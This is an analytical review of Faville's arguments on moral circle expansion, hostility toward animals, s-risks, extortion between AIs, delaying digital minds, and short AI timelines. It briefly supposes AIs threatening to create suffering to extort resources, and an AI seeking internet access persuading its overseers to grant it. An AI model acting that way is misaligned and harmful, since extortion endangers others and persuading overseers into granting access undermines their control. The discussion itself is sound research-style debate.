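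Whether pushing for more concern helps on average depends heavily on how much harm hostility does compared with the good that concern does. In the earlier random-walk model, the two are equally strong, so pushing for more concern helps on average as long as the chance of inversion is below 50%. If hostility does three times as much harm as concern does good, the threshold falls to 25%. If it does a thousand times as much, the threshold is about 0.1%. These multipliers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

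### When a little concern is enough

People who care about animals can still treat them badly when interests conflict. Some put themselves or their families first, as parents might when they buy the cheapest meat to save money for their children. Others think human interests outweigh those of animals, even when they try to be impartial. Still others may fail to live up to their own standards. Faville expects all three problems to matter less in a rich future.

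This changes which kind of concern advocates should want. In a poor society, it matters a great deal whether people give a pig's pain its full weight, because if they give it only a little, some human interest will usually outweigh it. A very rich society might prevent the pain even if people gave it a hundredth of its proper weight, as long as preventing it cost almost nothing. The danger would then be that people gave it no weight at all.

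That seems to favour a yes-or-no measure of whether a being is in the moral circle, with the threshold set at the minimum concern that would protect it. Faville nonetheless prefers a graded measure, such as the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a 2016 questionnaire that asks people whether a being belongs in the inner circle, the outer circle or the fringes of their concern. The main reason is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. Advocates may think animals are safe when they aren't if they set it too low, or overlook real progress if they set it too high.

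Faville doubts that concern tends to grow by itself once it passes some threshold, because lock-in could stop the growth, some groups may have dropped out of the moral circle in the past, and campaigns can backfire. If concern did grow this way, that would be another reason to favor a yes-or-no measure.

Abundance also does not protect against people who want others to suffer. It removes many of the reasons for harming animals as a by-product, but it gives someone who hates animals more power to act on that hatred.

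### The case for preventing exclusion

Partly for this reason, Faville asks whether advocates should worry less about expanding the moral circle and more about preventing hatred and disgust. One argument is that it may be easier to harm others than to help them. A good life requires many things to go right, and one serious failure can ruin it. Intense suffering also seems easier to produce than intense happiness.

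Faville finds agential s-risks, in which someone intends to cause astronomical suffering, much more concerning than incidental ones, in which the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. People who hated a group could attack it directly in a highly libertarian future, but Faville thinks they would be more likely to do astronomical harm by influencing the values of an AI that ruled everyone.

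Finally, there may be few other ways to help. If new foods replace meat, large numbers of farmed animals will exist only if someone sets out to create them. Assuming that living in large numbers is not good for the animals, that person would have to be mistaken about their interests or want to harm them.

So far, most human harm to animals has been a by-product of people pursuing something else, such as cheap food. The case for focusing on hatred therefore depends on how bad intended suffering could be, and Faville doesn't estimate how likely it is. If intended suffering is a thousand times less likely than suffering as a by-product, it would have to be a thousand times worse to matter as much.

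Faville cites Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) as a counterargument. Christiano reasons that anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever their values, has a reason to survive and gather resources now. Evolution has only weakly favored such agents so far, because animals rarely plan far ahead and humans can't reliably pass their values on to their children. Once agents can do both, the patient ones should gradually gain influence over the rest. Christiano thinks people's preferences about the distant future are mostly altruistic, so the future should be more altruistic than the present. Faville infers that few influential agents would want to harm others.

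Christiano doesn't discuss such agents, and selection for patience would favour a patient sadist as much as a patient altruist. His optimism depends on the values that patient people start with. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, but religious and political fanatics also plan for the long term. He expects people who care most about their own group to have only slightly distorted values, since wanting one kind of person to flourish is close to wanting people to flourish. This gives little reassurance about animals if the favoured group is humanity. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. Faville worries most about lock-in during that period.

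Faville is "very confident" that advocates should give some attention to hatred and dislike, and finds it "somewhat plausible" that they should focus almost entirely on reducing them, even if that means doing less to encourage positive attitudes.

### Scoring hostility

Ordinary surveys of moral concern could miss this danger. Faville suggests scoring each person's attitude on a scale such as −3 to 3, multiplying negative scores by some unspecified number above 1, and averaging the results. The figures below are invented, with negative scores tripled.

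| Group of ten people | Plain average | Average with negative scores tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight at +2, two at −3 | 1 | −0.2 |

The two groups have the same plain average but different rescaled averages. Rescaling also changes where effort seems best spent. In the second group, raising all eight friendly people from +2 to +3 would lift the rescaled average to 0.6, while persuading the two hostile people to become indifferent would lift it to 1.6.

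With any multiplier above 1, the second group scores lower than the first, but its score is negative only if the multiplier is above about 2.7. An average can also hide a very small number of extremists. If 999 people scored +2 and one scored −3, the rescaled average would still be 1.99. That would be reassuring if outcomes depended on what most people think, but not if a single powerful person could cause astronomical suffering. As a partial remedy, Faville suggests giving extra weight to extreme scores at both ends, in case the people who hold them have the most influence.

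### Gentler tactics

Worrying about hostility leads to different tactics from those Faville once favoured. In *Is skilled hunting unethical?* they wanted to stigmatise meat and thought "Don't eat dead animals" could be a compelling rule for the movement to unite behind. People could follow such a rule more easily than one full of exceptions, and opponents would find it harder to accuse its followers of hypocrisy. Faville also thought the Liberation Pledge, whose signatories refuse to sit where others are eating animals, might be crucial to reducing animal suffering in the long term. They acknowledged that gentler campaigns such as Meatless Monday might be needed first.

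In the later post, Faville suggests avoiding controversial tactics. They would like animal advocates to welcome people whatever their views on other political causes, and to invest in non-aggressive outreach to conservatives, poorer communities, communities of colour and the global South. They also suggest "possibly" putting institutional reform ahead of lifestyle change, since promoting lifestyle change may put more people off. Faville's 2019 note on the hunting post doesn't withdraw that post's advice, and the later post doesn't mention it. Still, refusing to sit with people who are eating meat is a good example of the visible, threatening behaviour Faville came to worry about.

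Advocates can make the moral argument without being confrontational. In *Notes on the Utility of Anti-Speciesist Advocacy*, Vinding reports that when the philosopher Oscar Horta surveyed people after his talks on speciesism, most accepted the arguments against it. The group Vegan Outreach compared four booklets in 2016, and the one about speciesism reduced readers' consumption of animal products the most, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the anti-speciesist message persuades people at least as well as other messages. It is little help in judging the risk of backlash, because people who go to a talk on speciesism are probably not the ones most likely to resent it.

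Faville notes that broad outreach may compete with efforts to reach the people who have the most influence over AI. If hatred does its worst damage through an AI's values, one hostile developer could matter more than many hostile voters. But Faville would also worry about aiming animal advocacy at developers, because that could backfire too.

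## Where Faville ranks this work among other ways to improve the future

Faville prioritizes worst-case AI outcomes over ordinary existential risk from AI because some failures would be far worse than others. They argued in a LessWrong comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that a project's value depends on both how much it changes the chance of a failure and how bad that failure would be. To illustrate with invented numbers, cutting the chance of a harm of size 1 by one percentage point is worth 0.01, while cutting the chance of a harm of size 100 by only a tenth of a point is worth 0.1.

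Shlegeris had considered only the odds. He supposed that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. On this curve, a little extra progress changes the probability of catastrophe, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same effort reduces the risk roughly 25 times as much when p is 50%. Under Faville's amendment, the safer world could still be the better target if failure there would be more than 25 times as bad. Faville's example was a world where alignment turns out to be easy, which would also make it easy for malicious people to build AIs that obey them. Faville doubted that failure is worse in such worlds, and noted that alignment research might do harm in them.

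Without a limit on this reasoning, any imaginable horror could outrank everything else. Faville requires that the risk not be "Pascalian", meaning so improbable that only its enormous stakes make it seem to matter. Faville doesn't say how improbable a risk must be to count as Pascalian, or put numbers on s-risks. In a LessWrong discussion, Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than the existential risks he was comparing them with, and that the available interventions are perhaps 10 times less effective. On those guesses, an s-risk would have to be about a thousand times as bad for the two kinds of work to be equally valuable.

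Whether any s-risk is that bad depends partly on the definition. An existential catastrophe is defined by how far the future falls short of what humanity could have achieved, while an s-risk is defined by how much suffering there would be compared with all suffering so far. Suppose all suffering so far amounts to 1 unit, and a civilisation spread over thousands of planets contains 100 units of suffering and a million units of happiness. That future meets the definition of an s-risk, yet many people would call it a success. Futures in which suffering dominates are existential catastrophes too, and Faville's argument is much stronger for those.

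The two aims can also conflict. An EA Forum commenter imagined a choice between an AI that is 90% safe against a takeover and reduces artificial suffering by 30%, and one that is 75% safe but reduces it by 70%. If the suffering would occur with or without a takeover, the second AI is better when that suffering is more than three-eighths as bad as the takeover. The person the commenter was addressing saw little conflict in practice, apart from competition for time and money.

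### What would push moral circle expansion down the list

Faville has never published a ranking that includes moral circle expansion, but in their main post on it they argue that reducing existential risk should take priority if humanity's survival would be extremely good for beings such as animals. In that case, even a small reduction in the risk would do more for them than advocacy could.

Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and its survival would be worth V to nonhumans. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × V, while raising V is worth 80% of the increase. If V is 100, the extra percentage point is worth 1, and advocates would have to raise V by 1.25 to match it. If V is zero, survival does nothing for nonhumans, so any improvement in their treatment is worth more. If V is negative, preventing extinction harms them.

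Faville doesn't say what they think V is, but they do say that work on attitudes or behaviour towards animals is unlikely to affect existential risk much, so its value has to come from making surviving futures better. In an earlier comment, though, Faville wrote that ending factory farming would reduce biological risks, climate change and instability in the food supply, each of which could contribute to an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The two statements are consistent if advocates can shift opinion substantially without coming close to ending factory farming.

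Faville thinks concern for future generations, by contrast, might remain very important even if reducing existential risk matters most. In that case advocates would want to influence the people making decisions now, especially if this is an unusually dangerous period.

The sign of V also matters for AI safety. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (2021) points out that such work makes extinction less likely, and so raises the chance of s-risks that require somebody to survive. Faville has a related worry about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. If people could check that an AI was telling the truth, an AI that wanted internet access might more easily persuade them to grant it.

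Faville left the main post unfinished while working on projects they considered higher priority, which is weak evidence of how they rank this work. They don't name those projects. Within animal advocacy, they would usually give the next dollar to farmed or wild animals. They probably care more about pets than most effective altruists do, because people may owe slightly more to animals they have taken in and campaigns for pets seem less likely to backfire. Even so, Faville thinks pets currently receive far too large a share of the money.

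### Threats between AIs

Faville considers AI work that prevents harmful threats by or against deployed AIs to be very important. An AI might threaten to create a great deal of suffering unless another AI handed over resources. The obvious defence is a policy of always refusing, because nobody gains from threatening a target that will never give in.

But Faville explains that the threatener can be just as stubborn, adopting a policy of making threats whatever the target's policy is, so long as the target would lose less by giving in than by refusing. Each side wants to fix its own policy and have the other adapt. If both fix their policies, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out.

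Some people expect superintelligent AIs to solve the problem of threats by themselves. For example, potential targets might cooperate in ways that discourage threats, though Faville thinks other factors could encourage them. There is also an argument that AIs able to inspect one another could avoid most of the damage from executed threats, even if they couldn't prevent the threats. Faville is not convinced that people can safely leave the problem alone, and says it motivates much of the research at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

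Christiano agreed that reducing civilisation's vulnerability to extortion was the best direct intervention he could think of, but he thought it less urgent than alignment, except where alignment fails. That exception matters a lot to people who are pessimistic about alignment, and Faville has advised them to concentrate on "losing less absolutely". In another comment, Faville suggested that research into how AIs should make decisions could improve even a future run by an unaligned AI. They added that successful alignment might not be enough, because somebody could use an obedient AI to launch a coup.

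This work has an advantage over moral advocacy because it doesn't require anyone to change their values. It would also make advocacy safer, because if threats rarely worked, concern for digital minds would give blackmailers less leverage.

### Delaying digital minds

Faville's first preference for artificial sentience is to delay creating it until society can ensure that it won't suffer significantly. Faville thinks this would be very beneficial if people can manage it, because creating sentient AI now would probably cause substantial suffering soon and might establish a form of exploitation that lasts into the far future.

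Faville is especially worried about whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. Once the technology exists, it might be easy for a sadist to make many copies of a mind and keep them all in extreme suffering. Faville treats this risk as the dominant consideration and would support any promising, non-confrontational effort to slow the research, even though emulation could also give people a kind of digital immortality. They also question whether emulated people would be trustworthy. Copying errors and a strange environment could make them behave unpredictably, particularly if somebody had altered their minds to make them more powerful.

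Delaying the technology has a clear advantage over persuasion here. Somebody who wants to torture a million pigs has to house and feed them, but software can be copied with only computing power. If one person in a billion wanted to hurt digital minds and had the equipment, near-universal concern for those minds would be little protection, but that person can do nothing until the equipment exists.

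Delay also has problems. A single laboratory anywhere could end it, and if computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, more people will be able to run large numbers of minds when the technology arrives. So the time gained is valuable mainly if society uses it to pass laws or learn which systems can suffer. Faville expects progress in understanding consciousness to be slightly harmful at present, which is awkward because nobody can ensure that a new kind of mind is free from suffering without knowing what makes a system suffer. The position is consistent if the research should happen later, after better safeguards are in place, but someone would then have to decide when it should begin.

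For some systems it may be too late to wait, since Anthropic has deployed its Claude models even though it regards them as possible moral patients. If these models can suffer, the remaining questions are about how to treat them, and those are questions for advocates. Faville thinks advocacy for artificial sentience carries somewhat more risk of harm than advocacy for animals, but that some interventions, which they don't specify, are probably beneficial on balance.

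### The case for putting moral circle expansion first

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of Sentience Institute, made the best-known case for a different ranking in 2018. He tentatively favoured moral circle expansion over AI alignment aimed at preventing extinction. His first reason was that he expected the far future to have roughly zero value on balance, with a significant chance of being very bad. He put the chance that the moral circle never reaches all sentient beings at about 5–30%, an estimate he said was based heavily on intuition. He feared that powerful beings would find new uses for weaker ones, as labourers, experimental subjects or entertainment. He wasn't very worried that factory farms would persist, because they are inefficient.

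His other main reason was that moral circle expansion is more neglected than AI alignment. Almost everybody has a selfish interest in avoiding extinction, so money should keep flowing to alignment, while digital minds and animals can't fund their own defence. When he wrote, the only organisation he knew of in effective altruism explicitly devoted to moral circle expansion was his own. The comparison depends on whether animal charities count, though. By his figures, a few leading ones spent about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the roughly $6.6 million that went to alignment.

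Anthis thought alignment was probably a little more tractable, because technical research tends to be easier than changing society. He considered this the best argument against his view.

Gregory Lewis, who had given Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the post, wasn't persuaded. He replied that the developers' moral circle would rarely decide the outcome. Developers who care nothing for animals might still build an AI that learns better values than theirs, and developers who care about all sentient beings might be selfish or reckless, or lose an arms race. He also doubted that the campaigns that help the most animals today are the best way to prevent an AI dystopia, and suggested that if developers are what matters, a petting zoo at DeepMind might achieve more than abolishing factory farms.

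Anthis answered that targeting AI researchers could provoke a backlash. He also thought that factory farming resembles the futures he feared, because most of society ignores its many victims. This resemblance addresses the petting zoo example better than Lewis's first point. It gives someone who has already decided to work on moral circle expansion a reason to choose farmed animals over pets, but it doesn't show that developers' concern would determine what an AI does.

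Anthis and Faville disagree less than their rankings suggest. Anthis compared moral circle expansion with work to prevent extinction, and deliberately left out AI work designed to prevent astronomical suffering. He found that work interesting but was unsure how tractable it was. Faville ranks it first. A person could accept all of Anthis's argument and still think that preventing threats between AIs is better than either option he compared.

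Anthis and Faville differ more sharply about caution. Anthis put little weight on confidence that an intervention would help, because every strategy for the far future is so uncertain. Faville draws nearly the opposite conclusion and strongly prefers strategies that hold up against known backfire risks.

Anthis and Paez (2021) made the argument in academic form in *Moral circle expansion*. They ask readers to imagine creating a world with a 99% chance of being a utopia and a 1% chance of being a hell, where life is worse than being burned alive while watching loved ones tortured. If the utopia and the hell are equally intense, and suffering counts as much as happiness, creating the world is an excellent bet. It becomes a bad bet if suffering counts more than 99 times as much. Anyone who would want more than 100 days of bliss to make up for one day of torture should therefore refuse. Anthis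 and Paez add that even people who accept the bet should be less confident in it because thoughtful people disagree.

This is a good reason to work on preventing hells, but it doesn't favor any particular method. Anthis and Paez call technical AI research a promising way to prevent s-risks, and they don't estimate which approach prevents more suffering per dollar. They prefer moral circle expansion because they predict that concern will keep growing but stop short of beings very unlike humans, such as sentient programs. They think groups already included are unlikely to be excluded later. Faville is less sure of that. The risk of exclusion makes advocacy more important if advocacy can prevent it, but also makes advocacy's gains less secure.

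### If little time is left

Faville thinks that most of the effective animal charities, even those focused on the near term, also help in the long term. Faville singles out groups that improve attitudes to alternative foods or reach neglected regions without causing much backlash. This judgement depends on the effects lasting, and advanced AI could cut them short.

In July 2025, two writers who mostly think about AI posted a review of the question on the EA Forum, at the request of the animal charity Anima International. They spent only two or three days on it, and their conclusions were tentative. They expected AI to change almost everything about the world by about 2035. A promise by McDonald's to buy cage-free eggs, for example, might mean nothing once robots run the economy, and McDonald's, eggs or cages might no longer exist. They therefore advised advocates to heavily discount any ordinary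 work that takes ten years or more to help animals, and to count its effects after the transformation as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last.

The effect on estimates is large. One evaluation of Anima's work in Poland assumed that corporate commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. The reviewers sketched an alternative schedule, without strongly endorsing it, that reduced the median to nine. They also mentioned a flat discount of 10% a year, which would give a reform about a 35% chance of still mattering after ten years and 12% after twenty.

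A commenter objected that the cage-free promise could easily survive, because AI might be no more disruptive than the internet, or people might still like McDonald's however strange the world became. A reviewer replied that a rise of about 40% in egg prices already gives companies enough of an excuse to abandon such promises, so a complete upheaval of the economy would surely do so too. Another commenter expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years and preferred a discount rate of 3% a year, which implies about 33 years of impact. Most of this dispute is about when AI will transform the economy.

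The review is a direct challenge to Faville's approval of near-term charities, but less of one to the rest of their case. Faville has a specific reason to expect effects to last, since lock-in could preserve present attitudes. The reviewers also take lock-in seriously, and tentatively suggested further research into preventing harmful rules from becoming permanent. But they doubt that anybody can predict whether spreading a given value will help. One of them pointed to the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which says that beings have a right not to have their genetic structure modified in harmful ways. This right sounds friendly to animals, but if it became permanent, it might prevent people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain. Like Susan's mistake, this would combine concern for animals with a wrong idea of what is good for them.

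The difficulty is even greater if the transformation comes within a few years. Lermen (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as predicting a fully automated research system by 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year at 60%. British abolitionists needed 46 years to get from their first committee to a law ending slavery in most of the empire. A comparable change in attitudes to animals is unlikely by 2028, so advocates would have to work mainly with the concern that people already have. But Anthis thought that if time is too short to solve alignment, a partial gain in moral concern might still have some influence on how AI turns out, whereas half-finished alignment research might not.

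Faville has pointed out that automated researchers could do a great deal of thinking in a few months, which might make slow, foundational work worthwhile even if powerful AI is close. There is now some evidence that research can be automated. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran their own experiments, and outperformed human researchers.

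That problem suits automation because experiments show which ideas work. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, there is more reason for optimism about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods than about conceptual research. Much of the work on threats is conceptual. For example, two AIs might reach opposite policies on extortion, and no experiment could show which policy was wise. People can still usefully start this work themselves. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can later give it to AIs doing research, which might otherwise overlook the subject.

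Moral advocacy gains less from automated research. Automated researchers might discover in a week which arguments reduce hostility to animals, but people would still need time to hear those arguments and change their minds. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for research relative to mass persuasion, which supports Faville's preference for work on worst-case AI outcomes.

A pause in AI development would change that calculation. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, lists a pause among the alternatives to direct research on the problems that would remain after alignment. A long enough pause would give advocates time to change attitudes and could also postpone sentient AI. Faville has expressed support for delaying artificial sentience and brain emulation, which is narrower than stopping all advanced AI.
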